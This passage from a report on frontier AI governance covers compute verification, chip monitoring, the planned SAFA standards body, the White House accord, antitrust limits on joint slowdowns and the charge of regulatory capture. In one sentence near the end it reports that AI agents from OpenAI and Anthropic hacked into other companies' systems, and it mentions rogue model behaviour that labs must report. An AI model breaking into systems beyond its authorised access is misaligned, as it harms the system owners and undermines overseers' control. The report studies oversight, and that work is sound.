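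A shorter window requires closer monitoring, and at some point the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the pause. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to verified safety research, the agreement can last for 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start. These figures are illustrative because they rest on assumed payoffs, but all are far shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, inspectors would count chips and allow training only in audited data centers.

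Anthropic's disclosure makes such a plan harder. backslashN fears that if frontier models need so little compute, a country could soon train dangerous ones in unmonitored clusters. Nesov thinks this depends on which model is dangerous. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and training has since become three times as efficient, a copy would still need 10^26 operations. In the sixfold example, however, within a year a few thousand chips would be enough to train one.

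### Chip makers and cloud companies

The companies that make and house the chips could check a lab's figures without relying on the lab. According to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can calculate the most operations the customer could have performed. It usually can't tell whether the chips were used for safety research, capability research or serving the lab's own customers. Several cloud companies also invest in or compete with the labs they would be checking.

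Customer checks identify who is using the compute. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify who their foreign customers are and report those that train large models. These checks can catch a customer using a front company, but not a known customer that misdescribes its work.

In late 2025 Nvidia described optional software that lets data center operators monitor their chips and can estimate a chip's location, partly from how long messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a reply comes back within 20 milliseconds, the chip is at most 2,000 kilometers from the server. A smuggler can't make the reply arrive sooner, only delay it, but could more simply avoid the check by not installing the software.

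A law could close that gap by making the checks compulsory. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei supports a Chip Security bill. The best-known version of that bill would require exported advanced chips to verify their location, but the regulator still wouldn't know what the chips were computing.

Rules on chips would reach much further than rules on labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100s. The 25,000 chips in the earlier example are about an eighth of one percent of that, so a regulator that watched only the leading labs would miss many places where somebody could train a model. Nvidia is better placed than any lab to monitor chips, but it has less reason to want a limit because it makes its money selling them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagrees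 with Amodei and Altman's view that the industry should slow down.

### No common yardstick yet

No firm has supplied a compute standard that its rivals use. Governments set the legal thresholds, although Anthropic has lobbied over how high they should be. Anthropic's 14-day rule binds only Anthropic, and Nvidia's location software does not limit training, even where operators use it.

OpenAI's loss figures come closest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for publishing them to its own disadvantage, since they show competitors where it stands. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and described this as responding in kind. This is a rare case of a lab matching a close rival's contribution.

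The two sets of figures can't be compared, however. Anthropic's best internal model has a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's has 0.732, but each company tests on different text, so the lower loss doesn't show that Anthropic's model is better. OpenAI's test text comes from its own code. Mint's *Explained* reports that OpenAI lists this problem among the measure's weaknesses. A shared standard would need common test text that no lab had trained on, and someone both companies trusted to keep it secret and run the tests.

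For now, the shared units come from outside the frontier labs. Epoch AI and Nesov both measure compute in H100s, so an Nvidia chip has become a common unit without Nvidia setting a rule. Anthropic compares its models with OpenAI's on an index that began at Epoch AI, a research group that builds no frontier models. A lab saves very little by adopting a rival's measure of danger, unlike a company that uses the Open Compute Project's server designs. The lab may also one day have to stop development because of a result on that measure.

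## Joint standards bodies, competition law and the charge of capture

No lab has persuaded its rivals to adopt its measure of danger, so in 2026 the largest labs tried to write standards together. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a joint body, and six companies signed a looser accord at the White House. Firms that would ignore a competitor's rule may follow a jointly written standard. But competitors who agree to limit themselves can break competition law, and companies outside the agreement may suspect it is aimed at them.

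### From Hassabis's essay to a Standards Authority

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body that would test the most powerful AI models before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA and generally have to belong to it if they deal with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA.

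Under the plan described in ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that independent technical experts would run the body and leading AI companies would fund it. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

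Fortune (2026) names Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the plan's supporters, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it thoughtful. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, which could block releases from the day it opened.

For a while the government seemed interested. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a July report that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal developed with the Treasury Secretary's involvement. The White House even drafted an executive order. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected, and the draft stalled, according to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find a consensus within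 the industry before the government got involved.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies' talks began before September 12, when Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed the work. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

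According to Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would support outside organizations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, spell out what the labs' voluntary promises require in practice, and set qualifications for independent auditors. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should run tests itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to do enough.

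The plan is less like FINRA than the comparison suggests. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and the SEC can overrule it. SAFA would have no public supervisor. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

Zuckerberg objected to new government regulation, which is different from Meta refusing to join SAFA, and in September the working group had not yet decided who could be a member. 李 reports that the group did not expect Meta or most developers of open models to be in the first round of evaluations. SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough.

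SAFA was apparently still a plan in early December 2026. The three companies had not announced a launch and were aiming for one by early 2027. Claims that a joint body is already operating may refer to the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three belong, or to the White House accord.

### The White House accord

Zuckerberg helped stop the executive order and then drafted the agreement that the White House adopted instead. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner in September. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that the conversation was with House Speaker Mike Johnson and that Huang helped gather support for the draft. On September 29, President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta,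 Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI.

The accord asks each company for four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

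The accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and promised the same day not to limit AI development. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed.

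The larger weakness is in what the auditors check. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not specify a testing method or a common auditor. Suppose one lab decides its filter should block 60 percent of dangerous requests, and it blocks 62 percent. Another lab sets a target of 99 percent and reaches 98. An auditor who asks only whether each company's controls work as intended would pass the first lab and fail the second. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually solve this problem, but until then each gains from setting targets it can easily meet.

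On December 3 each company agreed to form an internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a first board review. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

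A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on the dates with the companies. It began work in October by telling labs to report rogue behavior by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord gives the task force no way to punish a company that does not report such behavior.

In November six countries, including Canada and France, and ten AI companies signed another joint pledge, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed, along with the smaller developers Mistral and Cohere. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and nobody had explained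 how the signatories would enforce the pledge.

### When rivals may agree on a standard

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The legal risk of a safety measure depends mostly on what the companies have agreed to do.

| What the labs do | How American courts would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| One lab delays its own model | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
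| Several labs ask Congress for a speed limit | Protected as lobbying, even if the law would hurt other companies |
| Several labs write a voluntary safety test | Judged case by case, and usually lawful if the process is fair |
| They refuse to deal with anyone who fails the test | Much riskier, especially if they control something others need |
| They agree to release models later or train fewer of them | Hardest to defend, because it limits output |

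In a case-by-case review, the challenger first has to show that an agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, for instance by making products easier to compare. The challenger can then try to show that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a less harmful agreement.

A safety test does well under this approach. It leaves each lab free to set its prices, choose its research and decide when to release a model, and it gives customers information they could not easily find for themselves. Courts also consider how the companies wrote the standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390.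 Allied Tube, the largest American maker of the steel pipe, argued that it had only tried to influence a code that governments routinely adopt. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, because people with a financial interest in the outcome had controlled a private vote.

A 2004 law protects standards bodies that are open, balance the interests of the people affected and allow appeals. Courts must judge such a body's standards case by case. If the body has notified the competition agencies of its work and later loses a lawsuit, it pays for the actual harm instead of three times that amount. The law does not extend this protection to the companies that take part. SAFA might qualify, depending on decisions about membership and appeals that its founders had not announced.

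### Why a slowdown is different

If labs agree to slow down, their customers get better models later. A competition lawyer would see this as a limit on output, and competitors usually agree to limit output to raise prices.

The labs would answer that speed is dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that Congress had decided in favor of competition, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The labs could still argue that a slowdown would help the market grow by preventing accidents that would destroy demand for AI. That argument might get them a full hearing, but a cautious company lawyer would not want to rely on it.

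The possible damages are large. Suppose four companies agree to hold back better models for six months, and each of 50 million subscribers loses an improvement worth $2 a month. The total harm would be $600 million. Private plaintiffs can recover triple damages, so the companies would owe $1.8 billion, and a court could make any one of them pay all of it.

Competition law is most lenient when a lab slows down alone, which in Gan's model achieves far less than a common rule. Labs that want to slow down together would be safest asking a government to require it, as DuPont did with CFCs.

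### The subscribers' lawsuit and the request for a waiver

Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all expressed support for Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 18, six days after that call, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

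On the public facts, the claim looks difficult to prove. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, because competitors often behave alike without one. Four executives can each decide independently that AI is moving too fast. The subscribers would also have to show that they had lost something, such as earlier access to a model whose release was delayed.

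The private talks about a standards body could help the subscribers more than the speeches do, because they show that three of the four companies were meeting, although the reported subjects were testing and auditing. Hassabis's July plan mentioned a coordinated slowdown, but the proposal was public and gave the task to a body under federal oversight. The subscribers' case would look much stronger if the companies ever discussed release dates among themselves.

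Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, and Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about some of that work. Under current law, labs can exchange test methods, report incidents and agree on qualifications for auditors, as long as they don't discuss prices or product plans. But a joint pause could break antitrust law even if the labs had good intentions, so Amodei is right that some cooperation needs a waiver.

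The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption and published their answers in November as *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The panel is not a representative sample of antitrust lawyers, but there are good reasons for its view. An exemption for "safety" would encourage companies to describe all sorts of agreements as safety measures. With guidance, regulators could clarify which conversations are acceptable without changing the law.

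The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but customers could still sue. Informal encouragement from officials offers even less protection. In the 1930s, oil companies that bought surplus gasoline to support its price said that federal officials had known and approved, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this was no defense. The labs should therefore not assume that the White House protected them when it told them to find a consensus.

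Congress has already created a supervised antitrust exemption. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can authorize companies to coordinate for national defense. Officials must oversee the meetings, and companies that keep to the agreement have a defense against antitrust suits. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The act is meant to secure supplies, so it would be an awkward fit for an agreement to hold products back, but its safeguards are a reasonable guide to what a narrow waiver for AI might contain.

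### The case for calling it capture

*Regulatory capture* means that rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors away. On September 13, Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting."

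The charge of capture is strongest if a voluntary standard becomes compulsory, as Hassabis proposed. SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models, what tests they must pass and who is qualified to audit them. Its founders already have testing teams and safety policies, so they would find it natural to turn their own procedures into the standard. A newcomer would have to copy those procedures before it had earned much from its model, and such fixed costs burden small firms most.

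A waiting period can have the same effect. If a challenger's model stays among the best for four months, a 30-day review uses up a quarter of that time, unless the review overlaps with work the challenger would have done anyway. An established lab has to wait just as long, but it can keep selling its previous model, while the challenger may have nothing else to sell.

Developers of open-weight models have a further reason to worry. They cannot switch off or monitor copies of a model once people have downloaded it, so a standard that required every developer to do both would amount to a ban on open models. There may be a good safety case for such a ban at some level of capability, but three companies that sell access to closed models are badly placed to judge that. 李 reports that people in the industry already fear SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers.

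FINRA's history partly supports the critics. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, ran the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks in their study. This kept the gap between the buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when 12.5 cents was possible. A customer who bought and sold 1,000 shares could lose an extra $125. Two years later the SEC concluded that the association had failed to police the dealers and that the dealers had too much influence over it.

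Christie and Schultz found the pattern in price data that outsiders could obtain. A comparable failure at SAFA might be a test that the founders' models pass too easily, which outsiders could not notice without access to the models and test records. The SEC could also act on Christie and Schultz's findings, but no equivalent regulator would oversee SAFA.

### The reply: who else could do it?

Defenders of a joint body have two main answers. The first is that the labs know how their unreleased models behave, which safeguards failed and, as Anthropic's December disclosure showed, how much compute they really used. Rules written without this knowledge may be useless or may forbid the wrong thing.

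The labs' knowledge is a good reason to listen to their advice and require them to share information, but a weaker reason to let them decide. Outside groups have built many of the tests that labs use, and evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so outsiders can gain this knowledge when a company allows it.

The other answer is that governments have not acted. This is largely true in Washington, where the draft executive order stalled and Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. A voluntary body may be better than waiting for a federal law, particularly after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies' systems. But California, New York and the EU do have laws, so SAFA would operate alongside existing rules.

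Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, so they can fairly say that they turned to self-regulation because the government would not take part. Zuckerberg and Huang can't make that argument about the accord, since their objections helped stop the order.

### Who sits, who pays and who can appeal

The table compares the two American arrangements with FINRA.

| | White House accord | SAFA, as planned in September | FINRA |
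|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The companies, starting from Zuckerberg's draft | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far | A board with more public than industry members; the SEC approves the rules |
| Who pays | Each company pays its own auditor | Probably mostly the industry | Brokers, through compulsory fees |
| Who can appeal | No procedure | None announced | A punished broker can go to the SEC and then to court |
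| Penalty | None | None announced | Fines, suspension, expulsion |

The people the working group considered for SAFA are more independent than critics might expect. According to Stocktwits, the candidates for chief executive included former advisers to both the Trump and Biden administrations, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice was on a shortlist for chair. 李 cautions that the group had not yet approached some of the candidates. None of the six people named in the reports came from a smaller AI developer.

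The two possible scientific advisers show how hard it is to find independent experts in such a small field. Beth Barnes runs METR, whose staff work inside Anthropic, and SAFA would set the qualifications for evaluators like METR. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both understand the subject as well as almost anyone, but both have ties to organizations that SAFA's decisions would affect.

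On this evidence, the word "cartel" is too strong. SAFA had not set any rules or excluded anyone, and Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord requires so little that it could hardly keep a competitor out of the market.

But an industry can also capture regulation by keeping it weak, and the accord fits that description much better. A company that had campaigned against stricter rules wrote the text. The accord lets every signatory choose and pay its own auditor, and a signatory that fails its audit faces no consequences. Smaller firms lose little from this arrangement, but it leaves the public unprotected. The public has no seat, no access to the auditors' reports under the accord's terms, and nobody to complain to.

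### What could keep a joint body honest

The most ambitious remedy is to regulate a dominant developer as a utility. A regulator could require it to serve every customer on fair terms and control its prices. This would help a business that depends on one lab's model, or a small security firm that could not get into Project Glasswing. But utility regulation suits a natural monopoly, and the OECD counted eight developers at the best available combination of quality and price. It could also make a race worse. Economists have known since the 1960s that a utility with a guaranteed return on its equipment tends to buy too much of it, and for an AI lab that would mean more chips. A narrower duty, such as offering essential safety tools to rivals at a reasonable price, would keep most of the benefit.

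Open membership would answer Gomez most directly. If every developer above a certain capability could join and vote, the three founders could not write the rules alone. But a majority might prefer weak standards, and an interested group can easily pack a meeting, as happened in *Allied Tube*. Smaller developers could instead have a fixed number of seats, as small brokerage firms do on FINRA's board.

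An independent board can protect the body from its founders as long as the founders don't control who sits on it. Hassabis's independent experts would be less independent if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could decline to reappoint them. Fixed terms would help, as would a ban on holding shares in a lab and a waiting period before an expert takes a job at one. These rules would exclude some of the best-qualified people, who could still give evidence to the board without voting.

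Public funding would remove the threat that a lab might stop paying after an unfavorable decision. The money need not come from taxpayers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, gets most of its budget from fees that the industry must pay by law. A levy of 0.1 percent on developers with combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, about ten times what the AI Safety Fund started with. The most important condition is that a company cannot withhold the money, as it can under the accord by choosing another auditor.

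Congress dealt with the same weakness in financial auditing after the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but since 2002 a separate board under the SEC, funded by a compulsory levy, has inspected the auditors. SAFA's plan to set qualifications for AI auditors is a step in this direction, but without a public supervisor, the audited companies would help decide who is fit to audit them.

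Public supervision does the most to solve both the capture problem and the antitrust problem. A supervisor could reject a standard that excluded rivals for no good reason, hear appeals from smaller firms and tighten a standard that was too weak. Courts have also been more willing to protect self-regulators from antitrust suits when a public agency actively reviews what they do. In 1975 the Supreme Court protected the fixed commissions of stock exchange members for this reason. In 2015 it refused to protect North Carolina's dental board, which had told teeth whiteners who were not dentists to stop working. Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists, and no disinterested official had reviewed the decision. By going ahead without federal oversight, the labs gave up a possible legal defense as well as an answer to their critics.

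An official body could supervise SAFA by approving its standards and hearing appeals while SAFA ran the tests, much as the SEC does with FINRA. Amodei wants an agency that approves every model. Either version needs a government willing to say no to the companies. In July the White House was reviewing a plan for such a body, but by December it had settled for deadlines by which six companies would hire their own auditors.
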